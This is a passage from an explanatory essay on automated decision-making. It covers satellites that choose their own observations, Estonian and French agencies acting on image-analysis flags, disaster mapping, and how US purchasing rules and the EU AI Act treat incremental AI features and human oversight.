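Sherwood and colleagues report savings of $1 million a year and more than 100 times as many scientific events captured per megabyte sent to Earth. The second figure can rise even if the satellite finds no more events, because it sends less data about each one. Volcanic activity typically fills 5 to 30 pixels of a 256 by 1,024 image, and sending only those pixels and a few key measurements can cut the data by a factor of 1,000 or more. The figure also doesn't account for events the software missed.

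The experiment was due to run until at least early 2005. By 2006 it had become the satellite's main planning and control system and had automatically planned more than 4,000 observations since formal testing ended. It stayed in use until 2017. Scientists still ranked the targets but no longer approved each change to the plan. The software was slow by later standards, taking about an hour to analyse a picture and respond (Chien, Knight and colleagues, 2015), so the satellite could photograph an eruption again on a later orbit but not during the same pass.

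### Φ-sat-1 discards cloudy pictures

EO-1's cloud detector compared brightness at six wavelengths with fixed thresholds. In September 2020 the European Space Agency launched Φ-sat-1, a small satellite that instead tested a neural network trained on labelled pictures to recognise clouds. The network was meant to discard pictures more than 70% covered by cloud, saving the satellite's limited transmission time for clearer ones.

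The designers trained the network to treat losing a usable picture as a worse error than transmitting a cloudy one. This is the same kind of judgement as setting the threshold for a severe injury, although here only data is at stake. The network had less to decide than CASPER because it only judged pictures that the satellite had already taken.

### Ninety seconds to choose a view

JPL next had a satellite make the decision before taking the picture. NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes the first flight test of Dynamic Targeting, in mid-July 2025, on a briefcase-sized commercial satellite called CogniSAT-6. The satellite looks about 500 km ahead, finds the clouds and chooses where to point its camera before it arrives.

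CogniSAT-6 has no separate camera for looking ahead, so the whole satellite has to tilt forward. The angle of the tilt determines how much time it has. The times below come from *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025), and the distances follow from the geometry of an orbit 500 km up.

| Forward tilt | Distance ahead | Time until the satellite is overhead |
|---|---|---|
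| 40 degrees | about 430 km | 60 seconds |
| 45 degrees | about 520 km | 74 seconds |
| 50 degrees | about 630 km | 90 seconds |

With a tilt of 50 degrees, the cycle runs as follows.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt | The satellite points its camera forward | Before the countdown starts |
| Image | The camera takes a preview | 90 seconds before the overflight |
| Classify | A neural network marks the cloudy pixels | At most 6 seconds, including planning |
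| Plan | Software finds the least cloudy area and looks up the angle for it | Within the same 6 seconds |
| Point | The satellite swings back to look down | 60 to 70 seconds, starting during the analysis |
| Photograph | The camera takes the detailed picture | At the overflight |

The swing takes most of the time, so the satellite begins it before the software finishes. That leaves about 20 seconds for the satellite to steady itself and for any delays. Reading a full picture out of the camera can take minutes, which is fine in ordinary use but too slow here, so the engineers read out only part of the preview.

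Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) explain the planning step in *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*. The software averages the cloud cover along the direction of flight, which reduces the preview to a row of side-by-side strips. It then picks the group of neighbouring strips with the least cloud. In an invented example, six strips have cloud cover of 10%, 30%, 50%, 0%, 10% and 90%, and the camera can cover two at once, so the software would pick the fourth and fifth.

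| Strips | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cloud | 20% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| The same, with smoke over strip 5 counted as cloud | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% | 85% |

The satellite should point at strips 4 and 5. But if smoke covers another 70% of strip 5 and the network misclassifies it as cloud, the satellite points at strips 1 and 2 instead and takes a clear picture that misses the fire.

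Engineers work out the correct angle for each choice before the pass and store the results in a table, because the Earth's rotation can move the ground sideways by up to 42 km in 90 seconds. The satellite's software can only select an angle from that table.

The steep tilt also misaligned the preview's colour bands, so for the early flights the team switched to a network that used a single greyscale band. It found clouds well enough but was probably worse at telling them from smoke, since colour is one of the clues.

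### Why nobody on the ground can approve the choice

To approve the choice, a controller would have to receive the preview, judge it and reply within about a minute. Most satellites in low orbits are out of contact for much of the day. EO-1 typically had eight ten-minute contacts a day, or 80 minutes out of 1,440. Links through other satellites can provide contact at any time, but Chien and colleagues describe them as carrying kilobytes per second, enough for short messages but not for pictures. At 10 kilobytes per second, a one-megabyte preview would take 100 seconds to arrive, and by then the satellite would have passed the target.

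Faster links would shorten the delay, but someone would still have to be ready to judge each preview in seconds. People therefore exercise control before the pass, when they choose the detector and the permitted angles, and afterwards, when they see the results. This is about level 7 on the ten-level scale, since the software acts first and reports later.

In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) propose an autonomy scale for satellites, modelled on the levels for cars and aircraft. They intend it mainly for explaining autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public.

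| Level | What the satellite does by itself |
|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong |
| 1 | Also reports on its own condition and surroundings |
| 2 | Also forecasts risks and suggests remedies, which controllers must start |
| 3 | Carries out those remedies, and proposes mission plans for approval |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans, then reports to controllers |
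| 5 | Also sets the aims of its mission, with occasional oversight |

EO-1 came close to level 4 when it rearranged its own observations, although people set its goals. Like the weapons described at the beginning, CogniSAT-6 does not fit a single level well. It points its camera without approval, which suggests a high level, but in these tests it chose only one angle and did not plan a mission.

### Pictures that nobody can check

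When software on the ground labels smoke as cloud, the picture is still in the archive, so someone who later hears about the fire can look at it again, correct the label and use it to improve the software. They can't do this if the satellite has deleted the picture.

Suppose a satellite photographs 1,000 scenes a day and deletes those its detector classifies as cloudy. JPL reports that clouds can block the view up to two-thirds of the time.

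| Scene | Number | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 600 | 30 | 570 |
| Clear | 390 | 386 | 4 |
| Thick smoke | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 418 | 582 |

The detector makes the right choice in 958 cases, an accuracy of almost 96%, but it deletes eight out of ten pictures of smoke. A researcher who examines all 418 remaining pictures will find 30 cloudy ones that the satellite should have deleted, but won't see any of the pictures it deleted by mistake. From the archive alone, the researcher would conclude that the detector keeps slightly too many pictures and that fires were a fifth as common as they really were.

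Testing the detector on old pictures before launch can reveal some of these errors if enough of the pictures include smoke, but it can't show how the detector handles conditions nobody thought to include.

One remedy is to send a **thumbnail**, a much smaller copy, of every deleted picture. If engineers reduce the width and height by a factor of 16, each thumbnail has 1/256 of the pixels, and all 582 together take up about as much room as two full pictures. Each pixel from CogniSAT-6's camera is 5 metres wide on the ground, so each thumbnail pixel would be 80 metres wide, about the same as on the first Landsat. That is enough detail to recognise a large smoke plume, but a small one could disappear.

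Another remedy is random retention, which means keeping a fixed share of the rejected pictures whatever the detector's result. Keeping 5% would add about 29 pictures a day. With eight smoke pictures rejected each day, the chance that at least one survives a week is

1 − 0.95^56 ≈ 94%

After 30 days, the sample would contain about 12 smoke pictures. Dividing by 0.05 gives an estimate of 240 smoke pictures rejected in total. That should be enough to persuade the engineers to correct the detector, though the other 228 pictures would still be lost.

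Operators can also set limits in advance. They could forbid the satellite to delete anything near a reported fire, or make it keep every picture that the detector classifies with low confidence. The second rule fails when the detector makes a mistake with high confidence. Sending only a summary uses even less data. For NASA's Mars rovers, Sherwood and colleagues planned software that would search pictures for clouds and dust devils, and could send back the number and type found when there was no room to send the pictures. These counts help scientists estimate how common dust devils are, but they include any mistakes the detector made.

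Regular reports from CASPER, EO-1's planning program, gave engineers only a partial record of its decisions because each report had to fit into 248 bytes. A report showed which conflict CASPER had chosen to repair and how, but not the alternatives. Engineers could usually replay the decision on a test computer, and after a fault, operators could request more detailed logs stored on the satellite.

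Dynamic Targeting makes the loss harder to repair, because a picture the satellite never took has no thumbnail. The operators would have to keep a reduced copy of the preview instead. As an equivalent to random retention, they could ignore the software on a few passes and photograph the ground directly below, cloudy or not.

### Tests, plans and routine service

JPL announced the July 2025 flight as the first time a satellite had looked ahead, analysed the view with on-board AI and determined where to point an instrument. That claim is narrow, since Chien and colleagues note that Japan's space agency already routinely used a look-ahead camera to steer the main instrument of GOSAT-2, a satellite that measures greenhouse gases, away from clouds. TNW's *A satellite just used AI to make its own decisions in space* (2025) made a broader claim, calling the test the first time on-board AI had decided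 where and when to take a scientific picture, although EO-1 had been choosing follow-up pictures since 2004.

Ubotica, which supplied the AI processor, calls the test an "operational deployment" in *From Passive Observation to Live Earth Intelligence*. But for NASA's JPL it was the first in a series of tests, with operational use on a science mission as the eventual goal. The team had completed eight flights by the end of August 2025 and continued into September. JPL planned to look for storms next, and later for fires and eruptions. Few satellites can turn quickly enough for this, according to *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), which tested the pursuit of volcanic plumes.

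NASA's Federated Autonomous Measurement project (FAME) would use what one satellite detects to redirect another. EO-1 had already photographed floods and volcanoes in response to alerts from other satellites, but those alerts went through computers on the ground. NASA ESTO's *FAME* describes a network of satellites from different owners that divides up observation requests without a central controller. Boucher reported on the news site SpaceQ that JPL planned to have seven spacecraft taking part by spring 2026 and 20 by late 2027, and hoped for 60 by mid-2028.

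The agreements that followed were also for demonstrations. *Ubotica and Open Cosmos collaborate with NASA JPL* (Byrne, 2026) names two satellites, one of which is Hammer, also called CogniSAT-6. Loft Orbital, another satellite company, announced test flights starting in June 2026 and more on future satellites in 2027 and 2028.

Commercial operators are launching the necessary computers. By May 2026, Planet Labs (2026) had nine of its Pelican satellites in orbit with AI processors on board, one of them belonging to the Swedish armed forces. A month earlier, in Planet Labs' *Planet Ships Three Additional Pelicans to Launch Site*, the company's chief executive had said it was "working to enable" answers within minutes. On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA (2026), which makes the Pelicans' processors, promoted an expanded range of computing products for use in orbit. A processor on board means that a satellite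 could analyse its own pictures, but it is not evidence that customers receive the results as a regular service, let alone that the satellite chooses its own targets.

### Why few people have objected

Satellites have changed direction on their own for years with little controversy, while a car that did so with no possibility of a veto would cause an outcry. The difference is reasonable, partly because a satellite's decisions have more limited effects. CogniSAT-6 can tilt and take a picture, or skip one, but it can't fine anyone or send an ambulance. Software can also be restricted to selecting targets or adjusting measurements within limits that people have approved in advance. *Space AI* (2025) calls this "conservative autonomy" and gives the example of a Mars rover that picks rocks to examine when it is out of contact.

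Most mistakes also do little harm. If the satellite photographs a cloud, it wastes some storage, and if it misses a volcano, it can often photograph it on a later pass. EO-1 had at least five daytime chances in every 16 days to see the same place. Later passes help less with the short-lived events that Dynamic Targeting is supposed to catch, since a grass fire may be out before the next one.

Whether these choices directly affect people depends on who uses the pictures. A geologist who misses one eruption loses some data. Loft Orbital expects FAME's software to get information about fires and floods to emergency managers and first responders sooner, partly by "removing humans from the processing loop". If fire crews come to rely on these alerts, the software could delay their response by mistaking smoke for cloud. A missing picture could also mislead officials who base decisions about people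 on satellite images.

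## Official decisions made from satellite images

Farm agencies and tax offices use overhead images to check what farmers and homeowners have declared. Some of the laboratories that received the first Landsat data already used computers to classify land by type, and today's software does this in a more refined way. Agencies can now send a letter, carry out an inspection or issue a bill based on its results.

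### From pixels to facts on a map

The simplest method is to classify each pixel separately. Growing plants absorb most red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light, so software can measure how much green growth a pixel contains with the normalised difference vegetation index (NDVI):

NDVI = (N − R) / (N + R)

where N and R are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the ground reflects. Thick grass that reflects 45% of the near-infrared light and 5% of the red has an NDVI of 0.8. Concrete comes out close to zero and water usually below it.

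Classified pixels don't show where one house ends and the next begins, so engineers train a neural network on hand-drawn outlines to mark the pixels that belong to each object. SpaceNet, a public collection of training data, has more than 800,000 building outlines from six cities, according to *The Rise of Augmented Analysis* by Lindenbaum, Lewis and colleagues.

A third method, change detection, compares images of the same place from different dates. If a farmer mows the thick grass and the field then reflects 36% of the near-infrared light and 9% of the red, its NDVI falls from 0.8 to 0.6. A drop of about 0.2 is typical of mowing in Estonia. Clouds block this measurement but not radar, so software also calculates the radar's **coherence**, which is how closely the echoes from two passes match. Tall grass moves and grows between passes, which keeps coherence low. After mowing, coherence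 typically rises by more than 0.1.

Two measures describe the software's errors. **Precision** is the share of its detections that are correct. **Recall** is the share of real cases that it finds, which is called sensitivity in injury prediction. In an invented example, a town has 100 undeclared swimming pools, and the software can run at either of two settings.

| Setting | Detections | Real undeclared pools among them | Precision | Recall |
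|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 200 | 80 | 80 / 200 = 40% | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Strict | 75 | 60 | 60 / 75 = 80% | 60 / 100 = 60% |

The strict setting produces 105 fewer false detections but misses 20 more pools. Staff can measure precision by checking each detection, but to measure recall they would have to search for pools the software missed.

### Estonia checks the mowing

The European Union pays farmers subsidies for each hectare they farm, often on the condition that they mow grassland. Estonia's paying agency, PRIA, used to rely mainly on inspectors' visits to check this. With Tartu Observatory and the company CGI Estonia, it then built SATIKAS, which detects mowing in images from the EU's Sentinel satellites. NEREUS's *Sentinels Verify Agricultural Subsidies* describes how the system worked in 2018. SATIKAS used more than 100 radar images and 50 optical images each season, and a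 public map showed mown fields in green and unmown ones in red. PRIA used the results to decide where to send inspectors, but it ultimately aimed to decide payments without any visits.

By 2021 the software was monitoring about 100,000 grassland fields, according to EARSC's *SeBS Results Workshop* (2022). Estonia budgeted €6.5 million for mowing support in 2020. Money withheld from one farmer went to others who had met the conditions.

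In 2023 the EU made satellite monitoring standard for all subsidies of this kind. PRIA's *Pindalapõhiste toetuste taotlejatele toob tänavune aasta kaasa uued lahendused* (2023) called this the biggest change ever to its handling of area payments. That year 13,367 applicants claimed payments for nearly a million hectares. The software rates a field green if it appears to meet the conditions, yellow if the result is unclear, for example because the field is too small, and red if there may be a violation. Since 2023, a red rating has not automatically reduced the payment.

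PRIA's *Pindalapõhiste otsetoetuste taotlemine* (2026) sets out the current procedure, which runs as follows for a meadow that the farmer has to mow.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Signal | The software looks for a large drop in plant growth, from mowing or grazing, and finds none |
| Flag | It reports a possible violation to PRIA |
| Notice | PRIA e-mails the farmer |
| Reply | The farmer sends photographs that record their location, or amends the claim by 1 November |
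| Inspection | If the farmer doesn't reply or the explanation is insufficient, PRIA sends an inspector |
| Decision | PRIA's director general sets most payments by 10 December |

Suppose a farmer claims basic income support for 100 hectares at the planned rate of €110 per hectare, and the software flags a 20-hectare meadow.

| Outcome | Payment |
|---|---|
| The farmer shows that the meadow meets the conditions | €11,000 |
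| The farmer removes the meadow from the claim in time | €8,800 |
| The farmer does nothing, and an inspector confirms a first violation | €7,700 |
| The same, for a repeated violation | €6,600 |

In the last two cases the farmer loses the money for the meadow and pays a penalty worth another 10 or 20 hectares. Someone who simply forgot to mow may still be able to do so after the notice, if the deadline for that subsidy hasn't passed, so the system is more forgiving than a surprise inspection. Finnish officials Korhonen and Keränen (2026) told applicants in *Satelliittiseuranta 2026* that satellite monitoring is basically a reporting system and "not control". That understates the system's role, since its findings can lead to an inspection and a smaller payment.

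The software's main weakness is that it flags a field when it fails to detect mowing, so a farmer who did the work comes under suspicion if cloud hid it. Radar helps, but Aho, Korhonen and Nikka (2026) acknowledged in *Kevään 2026 selvityspyynnöt ja syysilmoituksen muutosvaihe* that Finland's food authority still had trouble with clouds, although it had reduced the resulting errors. Komisarenko, Voormansik and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting time series of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 to detect grassland mowing events*, used a "reject region", which lets a program leave doubtful cases unclassified.

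ESA, the European Space Agency, gave 90% accuracy in detecting mowing as the aim of a related project, which is not the same as a measured result. Even that could produce many false flags. Suppose farmers mow 95,000 of 100,000 fields. If the software misses the mowing on 10% of those, it wrongly flags 9,500. If it also flags 90% of the 5,000 unmown fields, it adds 4,500 correct flags, and its precision is

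4,500 / (4,500 + 9,500) ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the notices would then go to farmers who had mown. This is tolerable if a photograph is enough to resolve a notice, but it would not be if each notice led to a payment cut.

EU countries must also assess the quality of their monitoring every year, using field visits or detailed images, and estimate the error in the areas they report. An EU law of December 2025 merged three such assessments into one, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/148* (2026) adjusted the detailed rules to match. If the assessment samples fields marked green, it can reveal unmown ones that the software missed and that farmers have no reason to report. But it measures the system as a whole and does not help a farmer whose field was wrongly flagged.

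### Undeclared swimming pools in France

French homeowners pay more property tax if they have a built-in swimming pool, and many had not declared theirs. In autumn 2021 the tax authority, the DGFiP, began testing image analysis in nine départements. The project, Foncier innovant, uses photographs taken from aircraft, not satellites. The national mapping institute photographs the whole country every three years, and each pixel covers 25 centimetres. The Sentinel pixels used to monitor crops are about 10 metres wide, so a typical private pool would fit inside one of them.

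Software outlines pools and buildings in the photographs and compares them with the tax records. An official checks each mismatch before anyone writes to the owner. In August 2022 the DGFiP's *L'intelligence artificielle au service de la lutte contre la fraude* reported 20,356 newly taxed pools and almost €10 million in extra revenue. Of this, €4.1 million (about €200 per pool) was tax for 2022 and €5.7 million (about €280 per pool) was for earlier years.

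The two published error figures cover different stages of the process. Over 60% of the software's detections are false, according to a report by members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. The software has mistaken farm tarpaulins and solar panels for pools or roofs, and has assigned pools to a neighbour whose house was closer. In the cases left after officials had checked the detections, more than 94% of the owners confirmed that their pools were taxable, the DGFiP reported.

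The DGFiP chose this error rate because, it told the deputies, a setting with fewer false detections would have missed more untaxed property, which it considered unfair to people who pay. This resembles the lenient setting in the example above, and it works because officials discard the false detections before they affect anyone. The high error rate may also keep those officials alert, since people are unlikely to grow complacent about software that is wrong more than half the time.

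More than 120,000 owners had received letters by June 2023, after the DGFiP extended the project to the rest of mainland France. Even if the trial's 94% rate still applied, up to 7,200 of them would not have confirmed a taxable pool. Some owners may also have confirmed a pool that was exempt. A pool counts as built if its owner can't move it without demolishing it, which often can't be seen from the air.

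The extension was contentious, and one deputy called the trial unconvincing in a text published by the Assemblée nationale. But the project had cost €31 million by the end of 2024, and the DGFiP expected it to bring in about €40 million in extra tax for that year alone.

Since 2024 the DGFiP has also used the software to look for undeclared buildings and to update the official property map. It covered a third of the départements first, started on the second third in 2025 and planned to finish in 2026. The outline of a house on that map will then come from a photograph instead of a ground survey. The number of government surveyors fell by 29% between 2015 and 2025, and some of them fear that the project will be used to justify further cuts. A later report from the Assemblée nationale, on tax inspection in general, criticised the authority for overestimating how much AI would bring in and using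 this to justify staff cuts. If fewer officials have to check the same number of detections, more wrong letters could go out even if the software stays the same.

### Who has to prove what

In France, an official has to find a detection convincing before the owner has to do anything. In Estonia, PRIA can ask the farmer for an explanation based on the software's result. An Estonian farmer can therefore end up making a trip to the field because of a false detection, while in France an official spends some time checking it on a screen.

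The law puts much of the burden on farmers because they applied for the subsidy. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* makes applicants responsible for the accuracy of their claims. It also requires authorities to tell them about any violation detected through monitoring, so that they can amend the claim or provide more evidence.

The regulation was stricter about conditions that only a photograph could verify. Under its original version, a farmer who sent no photograph failed the condition, so the default was to refuse the money. In Estonia, a farmer's silence about a satellite flag leads to an inspection instead. In July 2024 the European Commission (2024) proposed to stop requiring countries to use such photographs. In a survey, half of the respondents did not use mobile devices to send them, and about half of the others had problems doing so.

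A photograph taken weeks after mowing is also poor evidence that it happened. PRIA starts receiving regular results in July, and by then a meadow mown in early June may have grown back. PRIA accepts only photographs taken with its own app, Iva, so a farmer can't use an ordinary snapshot from the day of the mowing. Farmers may send photographs through the app without being asked. Doing so after every cut would protect them from a mistaken flag, but they would have to collect evidence before anyone had questioned their mowing.

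A French owner's evidence is usually easier to keep. The bill for past years can reach four times the annual tax and depends on when the builder finished the pool, so an invoice may settle how much the owner owes. The deputies found that officials often have to discuss with the owner whether a pool is taxable, and that some builders had wrongly assured customers that it would not be. An owner who fails to declare a pool on time can also be fined €150.

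Both countries let people contest the final decision. An Estonian farmer has 15 days to object to an inspection and 30 days to challenge the payment decision. The challenge goes to PRIA's director general, who made the original decision. French owners can file a complaint with the tax office, and in both countries the last resort is a court. Few people are likely to go to court over a €200 pool tax, so the early checks matter more than the appeals.

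### Maps of damaged buildings

After Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, rescuers needed to know where people lived and which roads were open. When a dam threatened to collapse, officials needed the number of people downstream, which they could estimate by counting buildings. More than 5,300 volunteers outlined about 950,000 buildings across the affected areas by hand. Lindenbaum and colleagues wrote that this took about five weeks and argued that machine learning could speed up such work.

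The software would outline buildings much as it does for the French tax authority, but here a missed building is the more serious error. Suppose 1,000 houses stand below the dam, with three people in each. If the software finds 80% of them, planners will prepare to evacuate 2,400 people instead of 3,000. A family whose house is missing from the map receives no letter and has no set period in which to object, so if help comes late, they may never learn why.

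Judging damage from satellite images is harder than counting buildings. Research after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti found that pictures from directly overhead could not reliably identify damage, because a building can collapse underneath a roof that still looks intact. To find this damage, someone has to visit the site or obtain pictures taken at an angle. Officials who use a damage map made only from overhead images may therefore send aid first to places with visibly broken roofs.

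A model can also fail in a region unlike the one it learned from. For this reason, the DGFiP delayed launching its pool detector in France's overseas départements, where many buildings have blue roofs, until the software had learned to tell them from pools. Rescuers can't wait like this, and a disaster may strike a place for which nobody has prepared training data. Lindenbaum and colleagues take this into account in their six-level scale for automated mapping, where labelling buildings automatically within a limited area is Level 4 and doing it anywhere in the world is Level 5. They rated SpaceNet's six cities as sufficient only for Levels 1 and 2, at which software gives a rough count or makes suggestions to a person.

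Military analysts use similar methods to find targets. The American military's Project Maven, which began in 2017, uses machine learning to pick out objects such as vehicles in images from drones and satellites. That year IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, released more than a million satellite image samples in 63 categories, including hospitals, airports and police stations. A program trained on them could help rescuers find a hospital or an officer decide what to strike. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not require a person to approve every strike.

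## Why small steps are hard to regulate, and where laws draw the line

France's tax authority launched its pool detector as a named project with a budget, so members of parliament could examine it. Google, Tesla and OnStar mostly added functions to products people already had, and at each update someone could reasonably say that too little had changed to justify a review.

### The argument from small steps

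For navigation, the argument runs as follows.

1. A GPS receiver that only showed a position needed no special oversight.
2. If a navigation system needed no special oversight before an update, it needed none after it.
3. Today's navigation systems, including those that steer the car, therefore need no special oversight.

"Special oversight" here means checks beyond those that apply to all consumer products, such as an independent test before release. The reasoning is valid, because applying the premise about updates repeatedly leads from the earliest receiver to the newest car. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise, and the premise about the early receiver is hard to dispute.

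The argument has the same form as the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, so a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning fails, but hardly any conclude that there are no heaps.

The argument works just as well backwards, which is one sign that something is wrong with it. A car that steers itself through city traffic clearly needs oversight, and undoing one small update would not change that. If we undo the updates one by one and reason the same way each time, we have to conclude that a simple GPS receiver needs oversight too. Because the same reasoning leads to opposite conclusions, it gives us no reason to believe either.

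Clear cases remain clear without a sharp boundary. Drivers need headlights at midnight, even though nobody can name the minute when dusk becomes night.

Small changes add up, too. Suppose each update makes drivers 2% less likely to check a route for themselves. Nobody would notice one such update, but after 50 of them drivers check only 0.98^50 ≈ 36% as often as they used to. The premise about updates seems convincing because we judge it one update at a time. For any valid argument, probability theory gives the limit

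P(conclusion is false) ≤ sum of P(premise is false) over all the premises

If there are 100 updates and we are 99% sure that each made no difference, our 1% doubts can add up to 100%. The argument then gives no support to its conclusion.

Also unlike grains of sand, some updates matter far more than others. In April 2019, Tesla let drivers turn off the confirmation of lane changes. The software change may have been small, but it reversed the car's default action. That single update is a good counterexample to the premise, and it involves no vagueness. Google's switch to a neural network for arrival times took much more engineering but changed the driver's role far less.

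A regulator who reviews only software updates would miss some important changes, because a system's effects can change as more people use it. In the Italian traffic simulations, navigation apps stopped reducing emissions in heavy traffic once about 60% of drivers followed them, even though the software stayed the same.

### Thresholds, functions and cumulative change

A legislator can respond to the argument by picking a number. Many countries let people vote from their 18th birthday, although their judgment is much the same the day before. Such a threshold is arbitrary but clear, so companies know in advance when they need approval.

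The difficulty is deciding what to measure. A law that covered only models with more than a million adjustable numbers would include Google's model of route preferences, which has 360 million, but not Enriquez and Lee's injury formula, which has ten. Yet a missed injury can be fatal, while a bad route usually adds only a few minutes to a trip. A fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to keep their models just below it.

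Regulators can instead judge a system by what it does now, what people can still do about it and who suffers if it is wrong, however small the latest update was. Firlej and Taeihagh similarly propose that rule-makers look for changes in the human role instead of trying to define "autonomy". They distinguish direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in how the machine performs. On this approach, a company that removes the need for a driver to confirm an action has reduced direct control, and a regulator should ask what testing justifies the extra trust.

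Judging a system by its function also has weaknesses. Words like "recommend" and "decide" are imprecise, and someone needs an occasion to reassess the system after it changes.

Regulators can create that occasion by reviewing cumulative change. Suppose a rule requires a review whenever an update raises some measure of risk by more than 5%, and a company releases 20 updates that each raise it by 2%. The risk grows by 49%, since 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49, and no review takes place. If the regulator instead compares each version with the last one it reviewed, the third update triggers a review, since 1.02³ ≈ 1.06.

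However, each review sets a new starting point, so reviewers who ask only whether the system has changed much could approve one 6% increase after another. They need to ask whether the whole system is still acceptable, given what it does and the consequences. An arbitrary threshold does less harm in this arrangement because crossing it only triggers a review.

### Map navigation in American purchasing rules

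On 3 April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which sets rules for federal agencies that buy AI. It exempts "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded" and gives word processors and map navigation systems as examples. The wording comes from a law that Congress passed in 2022.

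Officials ask two questions to decide whether a product is exempt. The table shows the answers for Google Maps with its Gemini assistant and for a hypothetical version built for a federal ambulance service.

| Question | Google Maps with Gemini | Version built for ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Is the product widely available to the public, and not specialised or customised for an agency? | Yes | No |
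| Does it have substantial purposes or functions other than AI? | Probably | Possibly |
| Is it exempt? | Probably | Probably not |

The question about other functions is the harder one for Maps. Maps doesn't need machine learning to display a map, store an address or find the shortest path with Dijkstra's algorithm, but it does for arrival times, learned preferences and Gemini. In Vought's example, a word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI probably would not. Maps still looks more like the first. If people came to use it mainly to ask Gemini where to go, it would look more like the second, but no single new feature would mark the change.

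Officials have to judge the product as it is when they buy it, but the purchasing rules don't require them to reassess it after every update. The rules apply to contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to extend them. A feature added between the purchase and an extension comes in without a new decision.

The exemption makes sense for its purpose, because without it an agency would have to assemble a team of specialists and list potential risks before buying an ordinary word processor. It governs only federal purchases, and Vought expressly leaves out the regulation of AI outside government. The exemption is therefore not a finding that navigation software is harmless, and it does not limit what Google may do with private drivers' routes.

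### A much wider definition of AI

The companion memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), covers agencies' use of AI. Under its definition, no system is too simple to qualify as AI, and an AI system may be fully autonomous, partly autonomous or not autonomous at all. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count. The definition would therefore exclude OnStar's original airbag rule but should include the ten-number injury formula, because the formula's numbers come from data on past crashes.

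M-25-21 repeats the exclusion of map navigation, but only in its definition of an "AI system". Its requirements apply to any "system functionality that implements or is reliant on AI". Read literally, this means an agency could buy a map app without following the purchasing rules, but would have to follow the rules on use if it relied on the app's travel times to choose which ambulance to send.

Those rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, health, safety or access to services. Vought presumes that AI in the safety-critical functions of emergency services is high-impact. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, train its operators and, where appropriate, let affected people appeal to a person. When an automatic safety mechanism has to act immediately, agencies don't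 need a person to approve its actions, but they must still decide who oversees it and who is accountable.

Vought also defines the risks of AI to include cases where the software only informs a decision or "silently declines to take an action", as a satellite does when it skips a picture.

### Injury prediction under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers private companies as well as public bodies. Its Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as **high-risk**. Companies may still sell these systems, but must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. Point 5(d), as quoted in *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by the European Emergency Number Association (EENA), covers AI that evaluates and classifies "emergency calls by natural persons", meaning human beings. It also covers AI used to dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid, or to decide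 who gets help first.

Article 6(3) exempts four kinds of task within the listed uses: narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already completed, checks for unusual patterns in past decisions, and preparation for an assessment. The exemption never applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health or behaviour.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these provisions, but they are not binding law. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reported that consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026 and that the Commission had promised a final version by the end of the year. The examples in the table come from the Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page that accompanies the draft.

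| What the AI does | Classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes unclear emergency calls and picks out keywords | Not covered | It does not evaluate the call |
| Listens for signs of a life-threatening emergency and assists the call-taker | High-risk | It helps to classify the call |
| Models how a wildfire might spread | Not covered | It has no link to dispatch |
| Recommends where to send fire crews | High-risk | It has a decisive role in dispatch |
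| Shows rescuers where casualties are and their body temperature | Exempt | It organises facts without evaluating them |

Some of these differ only slightly. The transcription tool already picks out keywords. If an update made it show "not breathing" in red and move that call up the queue, the tool would be classifying calls, though the engineers might see the change as a minor display improvement.

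By the same reasoning, software that only passes on a car's change in speed and the direction of impact is close to the casualty display, since it reports facts. But under the draft, a task is not preparatory if the system produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, and scoring is unlikely to count as a narrow procedural task. A score for the risk of severe injury, meant to help a European emergency centre decide what to send or whom to reach first, would therefore probably be high-risk with no exemption.

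The European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. So having doctors decide whether to launch the helicopter would not keep a service like Japan's D-Call Net out of the category in Europe.

A company also could not avoid regulation by dividing the work among several components. Suppose a car measures the crash, a server estimates the risk and another program sorts the alerts. Each component might seem too minor to regulate on its own, just as each small update might. The Commission treats such a combination as one system if the joint output materially influences a decision about an individual.

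Several things remain uncertain about injury prediction:

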